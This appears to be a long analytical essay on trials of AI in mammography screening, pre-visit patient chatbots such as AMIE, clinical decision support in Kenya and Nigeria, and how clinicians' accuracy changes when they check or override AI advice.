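MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial at four sites in south-west Sweden, assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the AI-supported group, one radiologist read scans the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scans scored 8 or above, they could also switch on marks over suspicious areas after finishing their own reading.

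The AI determined how many radiologists read each scan, but the radiologists decided whom to recall, and they often disagreed with the AI. They were instructed to recall the roughly 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. When the software failed to process 342 scans, the women received ordinary double reading, so a technical failure led to more human attention.

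Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main result in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines figures from both papers. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one.

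| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no change in false positives. The extra cancers are unlikely to be due to chance. But the trial tested sorting and marks together, so it can't separate their effects. Removing the second reader from more than 90% of scans is very unlikely to have revealed more cancers by itself, so the 76 extra cancers were probably due more to the scores and marks that the radiologists saw. On allocation, the trial supports the more modest conclusion that removing those second readings did no detectable harm.

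Radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI support (31) than without it (40), which went against the trend. The difference could easily be due to chance, but these cancers can look subtle on a mammogram, so a service using this rule should count them separately.

### Why interval cancers test the allocation best

The number of cancers found at screening is a poor guide to whether a scan could safely get less attention, because it leaves out the cancers that were missed. A rule that gives low-scoring scans less attention could miss more cancers among them and still look like an improvement if it found enough extra cancers among the high-scoring scans. The missed cancers are found later, for instance when a woman notices a lump, and the cancer registry records them whatever score the AI gave.

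Counting only the cancers found at screening can also make a rule look better than it is, because some of them grow slowly and would never have caused harm. The two MASAI groups were assigned at random, so they should have started with about the same number of cancers. By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. With AI support, they diagnosed 76 more cancers at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. The remaining 65 may be cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening or later, and treating those earlier could help. Some of them, though, may never have caused harm. The next screening round should help to distinguish the two kinds, because cancers caught early this time will not appear in it.

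The same problem affects the rise in sensitivity. If AI support had prevented no interval cancers, leaving 93 in each group, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI support reduced interval cancers by 12%. The trial doesn't establish a reduction, because its results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI-supported arrangement passed, but narrowly. A large reduction was probably never possible. According to estimates that ecancer cites, radiologists could have spotted 20 to 30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram, which would be 19 to 28 of the 93.

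### PRAIM and the radiologists' choice

Radiologists chose which scans got AI support in PRAIM, whereas a computer chose in MASAI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, which followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every scan. The AI system, Vara MG, tagged 56.7% of scans as normal, and radiologists who used its viewer saw the tag in their worklist.

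For another 1.5% of scans, the system prepared a warning, which Eisemann and colleagues call the safety net, but showed it only if the radiologist had already judged the scan unsuspicious. The viewing software then marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change or keep the judgment. Having the radiologist judge first should limit automation bias.

In the AI group, the system prepared warnings for 3,959 scans and showed them for 2,233, and radiologists changed their judgment on 1,077. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of all cancers found in the group, although the other radiologist might have flagged some of these cancers anyway. Eisemann and colleagues left the outcomes of the 1,156 rejected warnings to later follow-up, and some of those women may have had cancers that the radiologist dismissed both before and after the warning.

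A scan counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two radiologists used the AI viewer, and radiologists could choose whether to use it for each scan. Some used it for scans tagged normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. The AI group therefore contained more of the easy scans. The researchers abandoned their original analysis and reweighted the data so that both groups had a similar mix of radiologists and AI predictions.

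| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before reweighting | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after reweighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before reweighting | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after reweighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Reweighting raises the apparent gain in cancers found with AI from 8% to 18%. It also changes the recall result from 16% more recalls in the AI group to slightly fewer. The AI group had easier scans, which should have lowered its raw recall rate. The higher raw rate probably reflects which radiologists chose to use the AI viewer, since some recall more women than others. The correction is sensible, and the result held up under several other methods of analysis. But reweighting can adjust only for recorded differences. If a radiologist avoided the AI viewer whenever a scan looked odd to her, for reasons the AI's tag didn't capture, the groups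 would still differ in a way that random assignment would have prevented.

After reweighting, AI support found one more cancer per 1,000 women. Of that increase, 0.6 per 1,000 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth inside the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers detected could be due to chance. A count of interval cancers is therefore at least as important for PRAIM as it was for MASAI, and Eisemann and colleagues expected the count to take two to three years.

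### Scans that no radiologist reads

Neither study let the AI clear a scan alone, but Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Readings would have fallen by 56.7%, and only 20 of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group would have been missed. The true number missed may be higher, because the 20 include only cancers that radiologists found despite the tag. Radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged scans in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group. The lower rate in the AI group is what one would expect if the tag made radiologists less attentive, but the comparison involves only 45 cancers and the groups weren't randomly assigned.

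AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, came closer to letting AI clear scans without a radiologist. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the scans of 31,301 women went through two arrangements in parallel. In one, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, the AI cleared scans it scored from 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI cleared 19,917 scans, which reduced readings by 63.6%. The AI arrangement found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for ordinary double reading, but it raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, which was more than the researchers had agreed in advance to accept.

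The AI cleared 11 women whose cancers the radiologists found, about 1 in 1,800 of those it cleared. Every woman also had the ordinary double reading, which protected these 11 but left the trial unable to compare interval cancers between the two arrangements.

Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis scans, which build up a layered, nearly three-dimensional picture, though these made up fewer than half of the cleared scans. The AI may be worse at reading them, or tomosynthesis may reveal more of the AI's misses by letting radiologists find cancers that nobody could have seen on an ordinary mammogram. A service that uses both kinds of scan shouldn't assume that the same cut-off is equally safe for both.

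A much larger test used Norwegian records. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* estimates that clearing the 70% of scans with the lowest scores would have missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists found, or 1.8%. The cleared scans would also have included 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers. Radiologists had missed those too, so the women with interval cancers would have been no worse off. But an evaluation that counted only cancers found at screening would report 107 cancers among the cleared scans instead of 732.

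These figures give a rough estimate of the reading time needed to find one more cancer. Clearing about 712,000 scans would save 1.42 million readings, or 13,300 for each missed cancer that radiologists would have found. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan tagged normal. At that speed, finding one such cancer takes about 144 hours. Whether that is worth it depends on what else the radiologists would do with the time. In a programme with long delays for women who already have a lump, those hours might save more lives elsewhere. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing the cut-off that accounts for how much of the caseload it removes.

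In Britain's new EDITH trial, a radiologist will still read every scan. The trial will test at 30 sites whether AI can replace the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). Recruitment has begun, and nearly 700,000 women will be invited (The Cancer Letter, 2026, *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*). In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

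### New scanners, software and populations

MASAI tested one version of one AI system with one make of scanner, so its result may not hold after an upgrade. PRAIM included scanners from five manufacturers, and during the study the software was updated ten times and the underlying AI models changed three times. But Eisemann and colleagues break down their results by age, breast density and screening round, not by scanner or software version. An update could have made the AI worse at a few sites without much effect on the average.

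The same version of Transpara sorted women differently in Sweden and Spain. About 10% of scans should score 10, but in MASAI only 7.2% did, so about 1,500 fewer women than expected had a second reader. In Córdoba, scores from 8 to 10 should have covered 30% of scans but covered 36.4%, so about 2,000 more scans than expected were read by two radiologists. The women and equipment differed from those used to set the scale, so neither gap is necessarily a fault. But a hospital that copies a cut-off from elsewhere may get a different workload and level of protection.

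A change in the share of scans above the cut-off is also a useful warning sign, because a service can see it at once, whereas interval cancers take years to appear. Suppose a site normally sends 72 of every 1,000 scans to a second reader. If only chance is involved, the number will usually stay between 56 and 88. If it jumps to 120 in the week after a new scanner arrives, someone should investigate before relying on the scores.

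This alarm would miss a fault that scrambles the scores without changing how many are high. Radiologists could check for such a fault by reading a random sample of low-scoring scans, but at the rate in Córdoba, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain no cancers. For a software update, a better check is to run the new version on stored scans from women known to have had cancer. A new scanner has no such collection at first, so the safest course is to have two radiologists read every scan until it does.

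Radiologists' performance can change as well. *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review, cites MASAI's interim results, in which screening with AI support found about 20% more cancers among the first 80,033 women. By the end of the trial, the increase was 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had learned to work with the AI and perhaps trusted it more, though the rise could also be due to chance. In ecancer, Kristina Lång, the trial's lead researcher, calls for continuous monitoring because the effect of AI may vary over time.

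### What carries over to conversations

A service that sorts conversations could copy much of MASAI's method. The trial measured how well clinicians did without AI on similar patients over the same period, which chatbot experiments have seldom done. It fixed the sorting rule in advance. PRAIM shows how hard the results are to interpret when clinicians can instead choose case by case. MASAI also followed the women whose scans got less attention. A triage service could do the same by checking hospital records a month later for every patient the chatbot advised to stay at home.

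That follow-up would have to be very large. MASAI planned for 100,000 women to rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers, which affected 1.76 per 1,000 women in the double-reading group. If 1 patient in 300 had cauda equina syndrome and the current service missed 10% of these cases, it would miss 0.33 per 1,000 patients, and an equally strict test would need more than 500,000 patients. Counting all serious missed conditions together would give an answer sooner, but could hide a rise in one of them.

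The sorting rule itself is harder to transfer to a chatbot, because a chatbot's reply affects what the patient mentions next and whether she stays, whereas an AI's score can't change what a mammogram contains. Calling in a radiologist takes little time, since radiologists see the same images as the AI and usually need about a minute or less, but a nurse has to read a transcript in which the important question may be missing. Delay is also less dangerous in screening than for the woman with back pain, who may have only hours, because a radiologist can read the scan later and most women come back for another in about two years.

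MASAI's rule is also applied only once to each woman. Any sensible score would put the woman with back pain in the lowest group at turn 1, so a service would have to score her again after every message. Repeated scoring would add false alarms. If 2% of harmless messages scored above the cut-off, independently of one another, about 17% of harmless nine-turn conversations would go to a nurse.

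## Patient conversations passed from AI to clinicians

AI models have begun to question real patients before a clinician takes over. In the best-documented study, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which Google built to interview patients by text, conducted the whole interview before a doctor conducted the appointment. This worked for patients whom clinic staff had already judged not to need emergency care, but the study was too small and too closely supervised to show how often the arrangement would fail in ordinary use. It also can't show whether an earlier or later handover would have been better.

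### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Between April and November 2025, patients with urgent-care appointments chatted with AMIE up to five days before their visit. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarised what it had understood and invited corrections. It then named possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. Of 114 patients who started a chat, 100 finished it and 98 also saw the doctor. The paper came out in March, and *The Lancet* published the study in October, which one of the lead researchers announced on Google's blog (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).

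A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen, with camera and microphone off. Seven physicians shared this work, and they had four grounds for stopping a chat:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant distress caused by the AI
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

The physicians never stopped a chat, but they sometimes added to or corrected what AMIE had said. Brodeur and colleagues describe three such cases. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the *Lancet* version, reports corrections or additions in up to six chats. The physicians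 also spoke to each patient straight after the chat to correct any errors they had noticed. Without physicians, the service would have left those errors uncorrected.

Two patients had to leave the study partway through a chat because they raised concerns the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. In both cases, the reason recorded at booking differed from what the patient wanted to discuss. A service that decides at booking which patients are suitable for a chatbot will occasionally make the same mistake, so it needs to check again during the conversation.

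### What no stops in 98 chats can show

An event that never happened in 98 chats may still be fairly common. If each chat has a probability r of needing a stop, the chance of seeing none in 98 is

(1 − r)⁹⁸

The chance of seeing no stops falls to 5% when r is about 3%, so that is the upper 95% confidence bound on the true rate. Dividing 3 by the number of chats quickly gives the same answer. The result rules out a rate much above one stop in 33 chats, but a rate of 1% would still produce no stops 37% of the time. The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study. If AMIE had interviewed all those patients and the true rate was 3%, about 44 chats would have needed a stop. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, the researchers would have needed about 3,000 chats without a stop.

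The bound also applies only to similar patients under similar supervision. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who seemed to need emergency care, and nobody in the study went on to an emergency department. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how well AMIE handles such patients in real clinics. Even without the screening, 98 patients would be too few to test this. If all 98 had had low back pain and 1 in 300 such patients had cauda equina syndrome, there would have been a 72% chance that none of them had it. The patients also knew that someone was watching, which may have discouraged them from arguing with AMIE or pressing their own theories on it.

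### AMIE's diagnoses and plans compared with the doctors'

Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians read the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had included it, or a very close diagnosis, in its list of possibilities for 88 of the 98 patients. It was among the first three for 73 patients and first for 55.

That standard was not fully independent of AMIE. No test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 patients, so their final diagnosis rested on clinical judgment, often by a doctor who may have already read AMIE's list. AMIE scored somewhat better on these patients than on the 46 with a confirming test. Its list may have influenced the doctors, but the difference could also be due to chance.

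Evaluators then rated AMIE's and the doctors' diagnoses and plans without being told which was which. Neither patients nor doctors saw AMIE's plans. The table shows how many of the 98 cases received the highest rating.

| | AMIE | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| List of diagnoses | 59 | 66 |
| Appropriateness of the plan | 64 | 74 |
| Safety of the plan | 86 | 87 |
| Practicality of the plan | 73 | 91 |
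| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | 66 | 86 |

Only the differences in practicality and cost-effectiveness were statistically significant. When evaluators compared the plans side by side, they preferred the doctor's in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25, and rated the other 47 equal.

This doesn't establish that AMIE and the doctors are equally good. The doctors could examine the patient and read the medical records, and many also had AMIE's transcript, so the comparison was partly between AMIE and a doctor helped by AMIE. On the other hand, the researchers cut each pair of diagnosis lists to the same length, which mostly shortened AMIE's. The evaluators may also have recognised AMIE's work. They guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were right. Brodeur and colleagues nevertheless present the 59% as a sign that the blinding worked.

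AMIE's confidence would have been a poor signal for when to hand a conversation to a clinician. AMIE kept a running list of diagnoses with a probability for each, and its confidence rose during the conversation whether or not its leading diagnosis turned out to be correct. In the 55 conversations that ended with the right diagnosis at the top of the list, accuracy was high from the first turn and then improved. In the others, accuracy ended about where it began. Brodeur and colleagues compare this to doctors who settle on a diagnosis too early. The difference between the groups could equally be due to some cases being easier than others, since the researchers sorted the conversations by how they ended. Neither group showed the decline in accuracy that would justify replacing AMIE partway through a conversation.

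The handover was unreliable. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, doctors reported that they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. In the other 44, they found the material helpful 33 times, somewhat unhelpful four times and somewhat harmful once. Some of the delay came from staff having to email transcripts, which a system connected to the medical records could avoid. If the woman with back pain had booked an appointment for a simple ache and mentioned the numbness only in her chat with AMIE, and no physician had been watching, her message could have gone unread for five days.

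The study took place at one hospital, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for it. It had no comparison group of patients who saw a doctor without chatting to AMIE first, so it can't show whether the chat improved care. It also can't show that the chats saved clinicians time, because each one occupied a physician from beginning to end.

### Leaving the advice to a physician

Another version of AMIE takes the history but gives the patient no individual advice. Once it has enough information, it ends the conversation and sends its proposed diagnoses and plan to a physician, who reviews them later and decides what to tell the patient. Google's researchers tested this version in a simulated trial of 60 cases with patient actors. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors took histories under the same restriction. Brodeur and colleagues report that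 AMIE gave the overseeing physician better histories, diagnoses and plans than any of these groups. The clinicians probably do better in ordinary practice, where they can talk to the patient aloud and give advice as they go.

When a physician reviews the case after the conversation, a wrong diagnosis reaches the patient only if the physician also accepts it. One physician can review many cases without sitting in on the conversations. Patients have to wait for the review, so a service that works this way needs a separate route for emergencies. The physician also has to notice any important question the model failed to ask and contact the patient for the answer.

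Other services bring the clinician in sooner or give the model less to do. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot run by the French health company Alan. A physician must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, which could be fast enough to correct a mistake about cauda equina syndrome in time if the patient sees the correction. Agents from the company Hippocratic AI can hand a conversation to a nurse, but they perform only low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks.

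Google has also tested AMIE over several visits by the same patient, again with actors. *Nature* published the results in 2026 as *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*. At the first visit, AMIE's plans were more appropriate overall than those of primary care doctors, and its follow-up recommendations were better. The gap closed at later visits, but the doctors never did better than AMIE on any measure, so on accuracy alone the study gives no reason to hand over to a doctor at the second or third visit. Google says 21 doctors took part and it has since launched a nationwide study of AI in real virtual care.

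### A model that checks clinicians in Kenya

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, clinicians make the first judgment and an AI tool checks it. The tool, AI Consult, reads the notes that a clinical officer types during a visit and warns of possible mistakes, with a red alert for the most serious. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. They don't have to ask the tool for help, and they can ignore it.

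An early study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), reported that clinicians with an AI support tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The improvement depended on fitting the tool into the clinicians' routine and actively encouraging them to use it.

A randomised trial then tested whether patients recovered better when their clinician had AI Consult, a tool that ran on GPT-4o. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician didn't.

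Adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians reversed the direction of the result. The odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. Such a reversal can happen when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, for instance, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. If treatment failed more often at clinics where most patients were in the AI group, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

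The clinicians' notes did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But better notes may not mean that patients received better care, and the trial found no improvement in diagnosing high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition, or in using antibiotics correctly.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at two clinics in Nigeria, where health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but physicians at the clinics, who examined the same patients, saw little or no improvement. An evaluation that relies on transcripts or notes, as most chatbot tests do, could therefore show a benefit that patients never receive.

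Part of the problem in Kenya was that clinicians often didn't act on the alerts. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Across all 1,000, clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 284. Ignoring the tool was sometimes right, though, because the panel rated the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 cases.

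Michigan Public (2026) quotes a Penda clinician who says she would have sent a child home if the tool hadn't prompted her to look again. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. Such cases are too rare for a trial of this size to measure their effect. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions in the AI group and 17 in the other, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events. The tool costs about four US cents per patient to run.

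The trial used one version of GPT-4o from May 2025 in a private network that already audits its clinicians' work. A newer model might give better advice, and clinics with weaker care might benefit more. Both gains would be small if clinicians continued to disregard good alerts.

### People who consult a chatbot alone

Outside clinics, most people who describe symptoms to a chatbot have no clinician watching and decide for themselves whether to see one. Bean and colleagues tested how well this works in a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

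When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The models alone correctly judged where the patient should go in only 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%.

Information was lost in both directions. Participants often left out important details, so the model had a less complete account than the scenario provided. The model still named a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations, about twice as often as participants named one in their final answer. It usually offered more than one possibility, and the participants had no good way to choose among them. Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in much the same way, and the model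 told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These results weaken any plan that relies on patients to notice when the model is wrong. Brodeur and colleagues also conclude from earlier studies that patients can't be assumed to play any part in oversight. The participants were not ill, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully or press harder for an answer. The models are also old, but a better one would repair only some of the loss, because it can't make people act on advice they have overlooked.

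This arrangement is weakest in emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues, also in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, on 60 scenarios written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It recognised textbook cases such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but told some patients with dangerous complications of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, it was also more likely to change its advice, usually towards less urgent care, when a relative or friend in the scenario played down the symptoms.

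The woman with back pain resembles the cases the chatbot missed more than those it recognised, because she mentions her warning signs separately and explains one of them away. A test with written scenarios can't show how often real users receive such advice, because their answers to questions may change it. But the test does show why a service shouldn't rely on the chatbot alone to decide when a human is needed.

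### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that breaks its own rules.

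Unlike most of the declines measured in medical tests, this one can occur without the user asking a harder question, and the correct response at message 200 is much the same as at message 1. It therefore satisfies the first premise of the crossing-point argument better than any benchmark does. But OpenAI gave no failure rate and no number of messages after which the risk rises, so its statement isn't enough to set a turn limit.

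OpenAI has since changed both the model and the system around it. In October 2025 it reported that GPT-5 behaved as intended more than 95% of the time in difficult long conversations. In Anthropic's tests from December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 86% of tests with several turns. The longer tests were also harder in other ways, so length explains only some of that gap. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 56% in the longer tests, which suggests that training can remove much of the weakness in longer conversations.

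Both companies have also added ways to involve a person. When OpenAI's systems detect that a teenager with a linked parental account may be in danger, trained staff review the case and can alert the parents. When a separate classifier at Anthropic detects signs of crisis, the user sees a banner with helplines. But in the test of ChatGPT Health, crisis messages appeared less reliably when the user described a specific method of suicide than when they didn't.

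Neither a parental alert nor a helpline banner is a clinical handover, because no clinician takes responsibility for the user. A parent may be asleep when the alert arrives, and a banner works only if the user calls. The companies' figures measure how well the model replies, not how many users contacted a helpline or came to harm. A service can't tell whether alerts and banners connect users with a person in time until someone follows up with those users.

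## How well clinicians perform when they check or take over

Connecting a patient with a clinician helps only if the clinician then judges well. Developers usually estimate a clinician's accuracy from ordinary work, where the clinician hears the whole story and no model has offered an opinion first. That estimate may not hold when the clinician checks a model or takes over partway through, and even a small drop in accuracy can change which option is best. At turn 5, consulting the nurse about the woman with back pain was the best option because the nurse referred 90% of patients with cauda equina syndrome. If the nurse referred fewer than about 87%, and the other figures stayed the same, consulting her would no longer be the best option.

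She could lose those three points by accepting the model's mistakes, rejecting its correct advice, getting out of practice, or missing something the patient said before she joined. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, warns that people do not always review as effectively and consistently as such arrangements assume.

### Accepting wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion* describes the clearest measurement of automation bias, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the researchers had chosen but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

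| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The radiologists saw an AI suggestion in both columns, so the gap probably overstates how much worse they did than they would have without AI.

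Some drop of this kind is unavoidable, even for a sensible radiologist. Suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a radiologist alone is right in 850. If she always follows the AI, she is right in 100 more cases but wrong in all 50 cases where the AI is wrong. In the experiment, the AI was wrong too often for this to be a good policy, although the radiologists had some reason to trust it after 10 correct suggestions in a row. For a clinician whose job is to catch the AI's errors, however, accuracy on those errors is what matters.

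Physicians also follow wrong advice from language models. NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for some participants and gave the others error-free suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted the model, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower. The trial doesn't separate the harm of bad advice from the benefit of good advice, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that does. Wrong recommendations made them less accurate than they were without AI.

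Automation bias may be weaker in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that prepares patients to see a specialist. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had PreA's help from notes by those who didn't. The paper calls this compelling evidence that the physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's text. The evidence is not that strong, because the notes would also look alike if PreA mostly suggested what the physicians would have written anyway. A few harmful cases of copying would also hardly affect the comparison.

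Even a clinician with no automation bias may catch fewer errors than her accuracy suggests. Suppose a model and a nurse working alone each misjudge 10 cases in 100. If their errors are unrelated, she should catch nine of the model's ten. But people and models tend to struggle with the same cases. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), an experiment with 69 physicians, the physicians were less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong, even when they saw no AI prediction. If the nurse alone would misjudge five of the ten cases the model gets wrong, her check removes only half of the model's errors. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, describes a recent *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper with a similar warning, that clinicians' reasoning errors and chatbots' errors add up rather than cancel out.

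### Overriding correct advice

A clinician can also do harm by giving good advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions, with or without an AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers compared the readings with the averaged opinion of five chest specialists.

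The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an area under the curve of 0.85. Combining its predictions optimally with the radiologists' would have raised this to 0.88. When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their estimates moved about 18% closer to them, but their average accuracy did not improve.

That average combines gains and losses. AI assistance improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI predicted with confidence that a finding was absent, and reduced it when the AI's prediction was uncertain. Assistance also made radiologists more accurate if they had been unsure, but less accurate if they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

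To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist combines the two opinions:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The AI evidence is the factor by which the AI's output should multiply the odds of disease, given what the radiologist already knows. Someone who combined the opinions perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1. In the best-fitting version, d was close to 1 and b was smaller, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its output as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image.

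Clinicians can make their estimates worse by counting the AI's figure as fresh evidence when they have already accounted for what raised it. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and the AI gives one patient a probability of 30%, which multiplies the odds by about 3.9. The radiologist puts the probability at 5%, because she can see that the smudge that raised the AI's figure is harmless. The AI's figure gives her no new information, so her estimate should stay at 5%. If she counts it as fresh evidence, her estimate rises to 17%, and even giving it half weight raises her estimate to 9%.

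Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting the AI's prediction could never make its help harmful on its own, because the radiologist would still move in the right direction, just not far enough. The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore reduce the underweighting but make the double counting worse.

These results and those of Dratsch and colleagues can both hold despite their apparent conflict, because a person can give an AI's advice too little weight on average and still accept some of its errors. The studies also presented the AI's output differently. Dratsch's radiologists saw a single suggested rating after a run of correct ones, whereas Agarwal's saw probabilities and knew that the AI had used only the X-ray.

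Records from ordinary practice can't easily show which mistake is more common. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or stopped checking properly.

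Radiologists could be rejecting real clots and also accepting false ones. Suppose 15 of every 100 flags are false. A radiologist who rejects 30 must be rejecting at least 15 real clots, and one who rejects 12 must be accepting at least 3 false ones. Patient mortality didn't change, but it is too crude a measure to detect errors of this size. Radiologists also varied widely around the average, with some rejecting half of the flagged clots and others almost none. A deferral rule that uses a single figure for all radiologists would be wrong about both groups.

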